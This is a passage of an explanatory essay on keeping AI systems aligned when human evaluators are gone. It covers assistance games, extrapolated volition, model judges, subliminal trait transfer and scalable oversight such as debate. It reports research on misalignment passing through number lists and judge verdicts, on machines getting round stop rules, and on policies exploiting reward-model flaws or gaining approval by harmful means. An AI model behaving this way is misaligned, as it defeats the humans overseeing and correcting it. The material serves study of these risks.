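The same reasoning applies to the example of the act worth +10 or −10. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 5. If the machine can first learn what she wants by studying her, acting without her decision has an expected value of 6. She benefits if the machine has learned this correctly, but if it hasn't, she can no longer stop it.

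Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that a machine would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the alternatives zero probability. He said a machine that started with a broad range of possible goals would observe, ask permission and act cautiously. He added that if it settled on a goal only 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

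Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops investigating once it expects to learn too little to justify continuing, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can now state would leave it far from human values at that point. Even a perfect rule would not make the machine let people switch it off, though they would have no need to.

Russell's figure measures how much value people would lose, not how many outcomes the machine would misjudge. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, one misjudged state was enough to cause a crash. More evidence may not correct such a mistake, because the same choices can fit different combinations of goals and errors. But human behaviour contains abundant evidence that people don't want a universe of paperclips, so the objection is more worrying for subtler mistakes than for that one.

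Russell and Yudkowsky largely agree about what happens when a machine has nothing more to learn. Russell says it could then maximise the average value over all the goals it still considers possible. Suppose an act is worth +1 on 99% of those possibilities and −50 on the other 1%. The average is 0.49, so the machine acts, although it would have asked first if anyone had been there. After a hundred unrelated acts of this kind, there is about a 63% chance that people would have stopped at least one of them.

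A machine that predicted its evaluators would be gone would have good reason to ask them as many questions as possible beforehand. Its designers would also have to specify whether the preferences of dead people count. If only living people's preferences count, the machine has nothing to do once everyone has died, but if what people wanted for the future also counts, it keeps acting on its last estimate of their preferences.

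These systems are also hard to build because nobody knows how to train a neural network to reason from uncertainty about human preferences. Russell hopes that future systems will combine neural networks with methods that are easier to program.

### Idealised evaluators

Other designs refer to what people would conclude under better conditions than any they have experienced. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Designers specify a process that would produce the values a system should have, instead of listing those values themselves.

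*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful friend would give him box B, or at least tell him where the diamond is. Yudkowsky extends this to humanity by proposing a system that would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The system would act where those wishes agreed.

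He describes three ways the answer can be unreliable. *Spread* means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, and *muddle* that they contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he did not. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. A distant wish should more readily lead the system to hold back than to act. Suppose humanity's remote descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

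The proposal includes safeguards against bad predictions. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. It keeps options open where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made. Yudkowsky writes that the rules change if we "scream", and that they change now if we will predictably scream later.

If nobody were left, the system could not call a programmer, and the options it kept open would stay open forever. It could still shut itself down or change course because it predicted a scream, but no real scream could reveal a mistake in its predictions.

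In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to define an idealised evaluator precisely enough for a machine to use. In rough outline, a mathematical model of one person deliberates in a simulated environment for as long as she needs, helped by an extremely powerful computer, and then writes down a goal. The AI system pursues the goal she would write, which it has to estimate because the full deliberation would take too much computation. Christiano says the proposal is not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he presents it as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restriction.

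The simulated person could also get help from copies of herself, each of whom could consult further copies. If everyone asks three copies and the chain is five levels deep, 364 people work on the question. Together they do about 61 hours of thinking, though each works for only ten minutes. But they all have the same blind spots, since they are copies of one person.

### What to collect before people leave

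These designs would need far more information about the evaluators than a set of preference labels contains. InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so recording one ranking takes about 18.5 bits. All the rankings would therefore fit into about 76 kilobytes, not counting the text of the answers.

Yudkowsky suggests that coherent extrapolated volition could work from a complete readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of that person's mind. His proposal covers all of humanity, so the system would need such information about billions of people, or enough about some to infer the rest. Christiano's definition needs information about only one person, but in enough detail to predict how she would think through situations no one has faced.

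Recursive consultation is less demanding, because a model only has to imitate how a person answers questions in ten minutes. Developers could collect many examples of such answers while the person was available. But the model's errors can add up. If each of the 364 answers is right 99% of the time and the result depends on all of them, the result is right less than 3% of the time, unless the copies of the model catch each other's mistakes.

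An assistance game needs records of what people did and a sound account of the mistakes they tend to make. People's explanations of their choices would help with both.

### Whether a counterfactual person can be a standard

In easy cases, what a person would have wanted can still be a standard after they die. If Fred dies before anyone opens the boxes, it is still true that he would have wanted box B.

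Yudkowsky recognises that harder questions may not have a single answer. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could write any, and small accidents along the way would produce different Freds, who would probably write different programs. "What Fred would have wanted" therefore doesn't identify one program. A designer could single one out by specifying Fred's teachers and the order of his lessons, but the result would depend on the designer's choices as well as Fred's values. Some philosophers tie value to actual people, which determines whose responses count but not how those people should be educated.

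Someone also has to check that the extrapolation still represents Fred. Yudkowsky jokes about a process that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and treats the movement of its leaves as his extrapolated wish, which Fred would reject. In everyday life, Yudkowsky thinks, a helper should not act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes unless the friend would readily agree. While Fred is alive, people can show him a conclusion and ask. Once he has died, a cautious system would keep to conclusions close to his known wishes, so it could not answer many of the questions for which it needed an idealised Fred.

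An exact simulation might solve this problem, but only by bringing the evaluator back. If a simulated annotator thinks and feels as the original did, she may well be a person. She could change her mind about the email, or object to being made to judge emails at all. A rougher simulation is a learned model that predicts her verdicts, so it is as open to over-optimisation as a reward model is. Even a correct prediction that she would agree is not her agreement, just as predicting that an unconscious patient would consent does not mean the patient has consented.

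### Copying the source of judgement

The designs described so far rely on predictions of what people want or would decide. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks how an AI system could form sensible reactions of its own to new cases. He studies a hypothetical kind of AI that learns as he thinks the brain does. It learns facts about the world, and it develops desires in response to a built-in reward signal, as people develop theirs in response to pain, food and social drives.

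If the system's desires keep changing, they fit the signal more and more closely, including its flaws. When human approval is part of the signal, the system may learn to get approval by kidnapping people's families. If developers stop the changes early, the system keeps its desire for something like "human flourishing" or "helpfulness". But each of these concepts is a loose set of associations that can conflict in new cases. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might be helpful in some ways and not in others.

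A person in this situation could imagine the conversation from several angles, and her social drives would give her a new reaction each time. The AI system has no such drives. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or develop new concepts that it does not care about.

He thinks people overlook this problem because of how they test concepts. "Flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good", so someone who asks whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing consults her own reactions to it. The concept then seems to extend well to new cases, but much of her answer comes from her drives.

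Freezing a reward model cuts off the fresh reactions that annotators supply. Byrnes does not think freezing is always harmful, though, and suggests that human compassion depends on something similar. On his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are physically present, and stops revising what it has learned when they are absent. This lets someone refuse to destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens for a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever find out. If the brain treated an absent person's silence as a sign that she did not mind, people would gradually learn to cheat their absent friends. By the same reasoning, it may be safer to freeze a reward model than to keep training it on a signal that no longer comes from people.

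A comment below the essay questions whether AI systems need human drives. It argues that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they acquired from human writing and from training on Anthropic's constitution. The comment also attributes much of morality to culture, arguing that for most of history people with ordinary human drives lived alongside slavery and saw little wrong with it, and that few had anything like utilitarianism's concern for everyone's welfare before the 18th century.

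Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate people, but he expects later systems to rely less on imitation. In a footnote, he adds that a model's good verdicts on science-fiction scenarios prove little, because the internet is full of such stories and of people's reactions to them. A new case would be as strange to the model as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. He thinks people absorb culture because their drives make them want to, especially from those they admire. Moral movements draw on compassion, a sense of justice or spite, and nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves because no such drive supports it. But he says the comment may have exposed a mistake in his account of why concepts seem to extend so well.

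Neither side measured how well models judge truly new moral cases. Reward models lose accuracy when they move to another dataset, which gives Byrnes some support, but the tests that showed this mostly used small models and did not involve moral dilemmas. A better test would take a practice so recent that nobody had written about it and compare a model's verdicts with those of people who had had time to think about it. For now, the comment's argument applies better to reward models than to Byrnes's hypothetical AI, because reward models start from language models that have learned from human text. The argument would weaken in a future without people, because no new writing would record human reactions to new things.

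Developers could also try to give an AI system human-like drives, which Byrnes treats as a different plan. Such a system could keep forming new judgements after the evaluators had gone, but its judgements might not match theirs. Byrnes notes that identical twins have very similar personalities even when raised by different families in the same country. But he expects that a twin of Nelson Mandela raised among the Yanomami of the Amazon would have had quite different goals from Mandela's.

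Developers would also have to decide which drives to copy, since human drives include spite and xenophobia. Leaving some out is also risky. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2004 that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that a system with rough copies of ten would ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep people safe by restricting their liberty.

### Fixing values in advance or relying on feedback

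Some of these designs set a system's standard before it starts work, while others depend on people's responses as it runs. The table compares what each design would need before people left and how it would handle new cases afterwards.

| Design | Needed before people leave | Basis for new decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Preference labels | The trained network's scores |
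| Assistance game | Records of behaviour and an account of human error | The average over goals that still seem possible |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of people's minds | Predicted wishes, or shutdown if they are too uncertain |
| Christiano's definition | A detailed model of one person | An estimate of the goal she would write |
| Human-like drives | An account of the drives that matter | The system's own reactions |

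When developers fix the standard in advance, they can test it before they use it, but any mistake they miss stays in place. Feedback lets people correct mistakes later, but it makes it harder to test how the system will behave when nobody is left to answer. An assistance-game machine may ask permission before every risky act while people are present, and so look very safe. When they leave, it may stop asking without any change to its program, because asking no longer has any value.

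Developers could test the machine by simulating a period when nobody responds, or add a rule that it must stop after a month without a response. But the machine's objective is to satisfy human preferences, so if acting is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0, it has a reason to find a way round the rule. Trains have a similar device, a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go, which avoids this problem because a train has no objective that braking would interfere with.

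## When models take over the judging

When no person is available to answer a system's questions, a developer can use another model instead. Many developers already do this even when people are available, because a model is faster and cheaper than an annotator. A model can label the answers used to train a reward model, score a policy directly, choose texts for training its successor, and grade the finished system. If models do all of this, human judgement enters only through the instructions people wrote and the human text and labels that earlier models learned from.

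### Training on AI feedback

Training on AI feedback usually starts with written principles. For the email to the professor, a developer might write "prefer the more courteous answer, unless it is dishonest". The developer gives this principle, the student's question and the two drafts to a judge, usually a large language model, and asks which draft fits the principle better. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the developer asks twice, swapping the order of the drafts. If the judge gives the polite draft a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.7 when second, the label is the average, 0.75. A reward model trained on many such labels then scores the policy's answers in the usual way.

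The polite draft scores ln 3 higher than the other, just as it did when 75 of 100 annotators chose it. But the judge's 75% is one model's confidence, whereas the earlier figure was a count of people, 25 of whom disagreed. Asking the same judge 100 times does not give the opinions of 100 people.

Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using the principles, then compared pairs of answers and labelled which was less harmful. People still labelled answers for helpfulness. In 2024 researchers at Meta and New York University removed the separate judge. Their self-rewarding model wrote answers, scored them, trained on its own scores and repeated the process.

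According to Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, much of the training that follows pretraining now relies on two methods. One is a language-model judge. The other is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares each answer's score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

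Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.70 and four answers 0.71. The average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the scores were 0.2 and 0.9, so a tiny difference in scores can change the policy as much as a large one.

Liu and colleagues report evidence from mathematics and coding that models that reason better also judge better, and that their judgements can help train even better reasoners. An answer key or a test program can reveal a judge's errors in those subjects, but not in questions of tact.

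Model judges agree with people fairly often on everyday questions. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched experts' choices between two chatbot answers 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts matched each other 81% of the time. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists weaknesses that researchers have since documented, including a tendency to favour long answers and the judge's own writing.

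Agreement on everyday questions is poor evidence of how well a model judges harder ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but the smaller model got only 41% right when it took the same questions as a multiple-choice test.

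### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model trained on another model's output may acquire more than its developers intended. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

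1. Researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a student model on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

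The student often names cats, but the effect is not limited to animals. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a teacher with malicious instructions. About 30% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were then misaligned.

They explain the effect by small changes in probability. Suppose the instruction about cats raises the chance that the teacher's next number is even from 50% to 60%. The log ratio of the new probability to the old is ln 1.2 for an even number and ln 0.8 for an odd one, which averages about 0.02 over the numbers the teacher writes. A single number is almost no evidence of the instruction, but over 10,000 replies of ten numbers each, the total is about 2,000, which is overwhelming evidence. In the experiments, the size of this signal in one example was only weakly correlated with how that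 example changed the student (0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers grouped the examples by signal and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85.

The same team reduced misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% by penalising the student for moving in the direction associated with the malicious instruction. The penalty requires measuring that direction, so it protects only against traits a developer has thought of.

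### How far the effect extends

Subliminal learning can depend on details of the set-up. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the Qwen model's answers to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. After training, as many as 50.4% did when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only about 13% did when the researchers removed that instruction. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the Qwen model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

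Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights. Their 160-million-parameter Pythia model was far smaller than the Qwen model and had not been trained as a chatbot, so both results may be correct for their respective models.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared starting weights. If the student and teacher start out identical, a training step that brings their outputs closer on any data also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other respects. They did not find transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues did, but it was usually much weaker. To measure transfer, they counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group, whose teachers had no favourite.

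| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also damaged the student model's language ability, so these figures may not apply to commercial practice.

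Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn so that each number appeared about as often as the teacher had used it. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. Much of the signal was therefore in how often each number appeared, which a filter that checks one reply at a time cannot detect.

A teacher's answers are also an incomplete guide to what its student will learn. In another experiment, the researchers gave teachers a liking for bears by training them on invented documents. First-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person ones, but the student acquired less of it. A developer who asks an old model about its values may not learn which of those values its successor will have.

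### Traits that pass through a judge's verdicts

In the experiments so far, the student copied the teacher's text or its next-word probabilities. A judge gives the student much less to copy. Magistrali and colleagues had a neutral Qwen model write five lists of numbers for each prompt, and used a second copy of the model as the judge. They measured how much more likely each list was under the judge when it was instructed to love cats than when its instructions were neutral. They labelled the list with the largest difference as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

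The student's preference for cats rose, but it fell when the researchers swapped the labels. For cats, the judge's choices moved the student almost as far as training on a biased teacher's own numbers, and for lions they moved it nearly seven times as far. In some cases a second round of judging and training strengthened the effect. Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit. Picking the best and the worst of five lists can convey up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, but that is still far less than a page of the teacher's numbers can convey.

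This judge was artificial, because the researchers selected lists by comparing its biased and neutral scores, and nobody subtracts a neutral judge's score in ordinary training. Kim and Choi tested the more realistic case with GRPO. Their students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that favoured one animal, such as elephants, scored them. They paired each run with another whose judge favoured a different animal, to separate the effect of the animal from everything else the student learned. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. Two failed an initial check, and in 17 of the other 46 the student's preference clearly moved towards its judge's animal. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared.

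The shifts were small. In one example from Kim and Choi, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the twin runs. In several combinations, the animals the students actually named hardly changed. The students had fewer than 2 billion parameters. The researchers did not detect transfer from judges based on a different family of models.

Some judges scoring syllables gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with the name of the animal in their instruction. Judges scoring numbers slightly preferred larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. Most of these number preferences remained when the instruction was changed from loving the animal to hating it. Out of six combinations, transfer occurred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate the animal, and in two when the instruction merely mentioned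 it. The students were therefore largely picking up an association with a word rather than an attitude.

### What this shows about inheriting values

These experiments show that a developer cannot control what a successor inherits just by reading the training data or by limiting the teacher to giving verdicts. A preference for a particular animal is harmless, but Kim and Choi report that judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers can also influence their students' answers.

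The experiments do not show that a model can pass on human judgement reliably. The trait reached the student in 17 of 46 combinations, and its transfer depended on which letters were in an animal's name. This is more like an accidental effect of training than the passing on of judgement. If an annotator valued honesty because dishonesty harms people, the model that replaced her would need to connect honesty with harm in new cases, and none of these tests measured anything like that. They do give a reason to expect a judge's faults to spread along with its merits, since the same training transmits both.

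*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) measured how the values a model expresses change after pretraining, and found that different methods of preference training produced different values from identical preference data. Christian and colleagues cite a study by Sonia Murthy and colleagues in which differences between base models narrowed during RLHF but never disappeared, much as the leanings towards freedom and love did. Two developers who inherited the same labels could therefore end up with models that express different values if they chose different base models or training methods.

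Small changes could add up over many generations of models. If each new model retained 90% of a trait, about 35% of it would be left after ten generations. If each one strengthened the trait by 10%, the trait would be about 2.6 times as strong by then. Magistrali and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to tell whether such changes continue, level off or reverse.

### The circularity argument

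A policy trained on a reward model's scores will score well when the same reward model grades it, whether the reward model scores outputs as the annotators would have or has a serious flaw that the policy learned to exploit. A high score therefore does not help a developer tell which is the case.

Suppose the developer was 70% confident that the reward model was sound, and a trained policy would pass the reward model's own test 98% of the time whether or not the reward model was flawed. If the policy passes, the developer should still be 70% confident. Now suppose the policy would pass a second test 98% of the time if the reward model was sound, but only 20% of the time if it was flawed. Passing the second test instead would raise the developer's confidence to (0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92%.

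Using a second model as the judge does not avoid the problem if that judge learned from the first model's verdicts, or if both learned from the same labels. If each model trains and approves the next, the successive models could pass every test for decades while moving steadily away from what the annotators wanted.

The argument has limits. A low score would still show that training had failed. A developer can also detect inconsistencies in a reward model's scores, for instance by presenting the same two answers in a different order. But consistency tests would not catch a reward model that always scored flattery above honesty.

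An annotator's verdict can conflict with things she did not choose, such as a friend's anger, the failure of a plan or her own regret. This is a reply to the objection that people are in the same position as a reward model, with only human judgement to check human judgement. A check is useful because a flawed standard might fail it. When people are no longer available, such a check might come from three places: other judges, the inside of the reward model, and human labels not used in training.

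### Agreement between judges

If three models trained separately by different teams all rate an answer as good, it seems unlikely that all three are wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Then all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but they share a blind spot that makes them all wrong in the same 10% of cases. Their other errors remain independent. They are unanimously right in about 63% of cases and unanimously wrong in about 10%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 86% of the time. Adding more judges with the same blind spot could not raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

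To find out how far models share errors, Goel and colleagues adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The simplest version of the adjusted measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

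If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

They used it to compare nine judges with 39 other models on 8,707 exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since the models most similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. They also found that more capable models made more similar errors. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the questions had right answers, so the figures may differ for current models and for questions of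 value.

Judges can also resemble each other because they started from the same language model. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounts for over a quarter of the variation in how ten reward models ranked words. Judges from different model families are therefore more informative than several from one family. Kim and Choi's results suggest that they may also be less likely to pass hidden traits to a student model. But in one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, a teacher based on a different model from the student's transmitted more than one based on the same model in 13 of 30 pairs.

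Comparing judges can reveal mistakes that only one of them makes. When two judges disagree about what the annotators would have said, at least one must be wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Comparing them cannot reveal an error that all the judges learned from the same annotators or the same human text. If most annotators were fooled by confident wrong answers, judges trained on their labels will agree that such answers are good.

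### Inspecting the reward model

A developer can also look for mistakes in the reward model directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the finding about freedom and love. The researchers used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the same kind of question about the greatest or worst thing ever. A Llama-based model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a Gemma-based model about 256,000, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. Testing all of them guarantees finding the highest- and lowest-scoring answers of that length.

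One small Gemma-based reward model ranked variations of "love", "wonder" and "hope" at the top of its list, along with "felicity". It ranked "blacks" and "pathologist" near the bottom, among words such as "killers" and "Hitler". Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that training against harmful answers may be responsible. If words for these groups appear mostly in hateful messages in the training data, a model can learn to penalise the words as well as the hatred.

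The search found other patterns that no annotator would have endorsed as a principle. Reward models gave higher scores to common words, and models with similar training ranked words very differently. They also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when scoring answers to questions about the greatest thing, and did the opposite for questions about the worst. Christian and colleagues compare this to the way wording influences people's choices.

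An average accuracy figure would not have shown any of this. But the method becomes impractical for longer answers, because the Gemma vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers and about 5 × 10^48 nine-token answers. For longer answers, the team searched by following the model's internal gradients towards high scores, which can find bad answers but cannot show that none remain. The researchers also needed the reward model's weights, and in 2025 they noted that no major laboratory had released a reward model.

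Inspection can also help researchers anticipate hidden traits before training starts. Kim and Choi compared two judges' scores on the student's existing outputs, estimated which outputs would shift the student's preferences, and used those estimates to predict where transfer would occur. They could do this because they knew which two animals to compare.

The search can show what a reward model favours, but someone still has to recognise which of those preferences are mistakes. "Pathologist" looks out of place beside "killers" because the reader knows what pathologists do and does not regard them as evil. Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with votes on EloEverything, a website where people choose between concepts, people and things from Wikipedia. If the annotators have gone but other people remain, those people can read the lists and object. If nobody remains,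 another model would have to check the lists, and it might have learned the same associations.

### Human labels set aside in advance

Before the evaluators leave, a developer could set aside some of their verdicts and never train on them. A policy or judge that had drifted from the evaluators' preferences could fail a test against these verdicts, so passing the test, unlike agreement between models, would be evidence that a model still matches what the evaluators preferred.

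The test detects errors only on the kinds of case it contains. If all the labels concern emails from students, the test will not show how a policy handles legal advice. Results also depend on the instructions the model is given. A developer who tested Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving student model without its usual opening instruction would have found little sign of the trait. It would therefore be wise to collect labels on unusual cases, under several sets of instructions, and on answers from policies trained hard against the reward model, since over-optimisation produces answers that ordinary users rarely see.

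If the same annotators label both the training data and the reserved cases, the mistakes they share will appear in both. A model that rates an invented excuse highly will pass the test if the annotators approved of the excuse too. To catch such mistakes, the developer could have people with more time and better information judge some of the reserved cases. This still would not show how the evaluators would have changed their minds later.

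The labels also become less reliable as a test when developers reuse them to choose between judges. With 1,000 reserved comparisons, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time will usually score within 2.7 points of that figure. If a developer tests 100 equally good judges whose errors are independent and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 78.4% on average, although the judge's true rate of agreement is still 75%. The score is inflated even though no judge trained on the labels, because the developer used them to choose the judge.

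The developer could instead divide the labels into ten batches and use each batch for only one test. Each test would then have a margin of error of about 8.5 points instead of 2.7, so a decline from 75% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. After the tenth test, the developer would have no unused labels and no evaluators to provide more.

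## What follows for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), it responds to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as both understanding a process and controlling it.

### Where people judge in three methods

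Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge then picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose flaws in the other's claims. The judge evaluates the debate, so they may not need to work through the whole problem. Someone who could not check a 40-page proof might be able to check the one line that the debaters end up disputing. Many experiments replace the human judge with a weaker language model.

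In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, people's preferences train a reward model, the reward model trains an AI system, and that system helps people judge a harder task. Their verdicts then train the next reward model. For example, someone without time to read a long novel could have one system summarise each chapter, then judge whether another system's account of the plot matches the summaries. Human verdicts enter at every level as long as people use the help to judge for themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a structure in which the reward models give feedback to other models. If nobody adds new verdicts, human judgement enters only at the first level.

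In *weak-to-strong training*, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and hope it learns the intended task without the weaker model's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using the weak model to represent people who will one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. Human verdicts reach the strong model only through the weak model's labels. Le and colleagues trained reward models this way and found that they lost accuracy when applied to another dataset.

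### Assistance and succession

Two different arguments can support these methods. The argument from *assistance* runs as follows.

1. Judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it.
2. When judging is still too hard, an AI system can help, for instance by pointing out flaws or dividing the work into smaller questions.
3. People with this help can correctly judge some work that they could not judge alone.
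4. Developers can use those verdicts to train better systems, including better helpers.
5. So human judgement can extend well beyond what people can judge alone.

The argument from *succession* reaches a bolder conclusion.

1. People can check an early AI system well enough to trust it.
2. A trusted system can check a slightly more capable successor well enough to make it trustworthy too.
3. The successor then judges the next system by the standard that people started with.
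4. Repeating this produces trustworthy systems of any level of capability.
5. So people eventually need not judge.

In the argument from assistance, a person always gives verdicts. A reward model may score thousands of answers between her verdicts, but she can read a sample and overrule the scores. If she left, the helpers would have no human judgement to extend.

Only the argument from succession requires models to carry human judgement after the evaluators are gone. It therefore faces the same circularity as a reward model that grades the policy it trained.

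### How much help improves a verdict

Judging work is not always easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, but a reviewer has to search a whole program for a vulnerability that a programmer can hide in one line. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reduces the difficulty by having judges decide only whether a specific, falsifiable claim holds, such as "this step divides by zero". A proof can be refuted this way, because one false step is enough. Tact is harder to divide into such claims, because an email can be tactless even if no single sentence is.

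Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge questions outside their expertise. Their experiments involved 507 human judges in total and covered ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

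The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy of the model argued for one statement, which might be true or false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Weighted voting among several judges of a debate gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains support the argument from assistance, but individual judges started below the 50% that guessing would score and ended slightly above it. A system trained on their verdicts would still be rewarded for the wrong answer about 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transferred to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

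The debates did not reliably improve language models' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models already had far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges, so they had less to gain. Even so, developers cannot assume a method that helps human judges will also help the models that replace them.

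People are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one language model, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

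An assistant can improve a judge's verdicts only if it adds information the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied five pairings in which a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairings.

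If the same is true of people, assistance has a limit. A reviewer can test a critic's claim that a program fails on negative input by running the program. But if an objection is too complicated for her to check, she can only decide whether to trust the critic, so her verdict depends on the critic's judgement. The argument from assistance then starts to need the same premises as the argument from succession.

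### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

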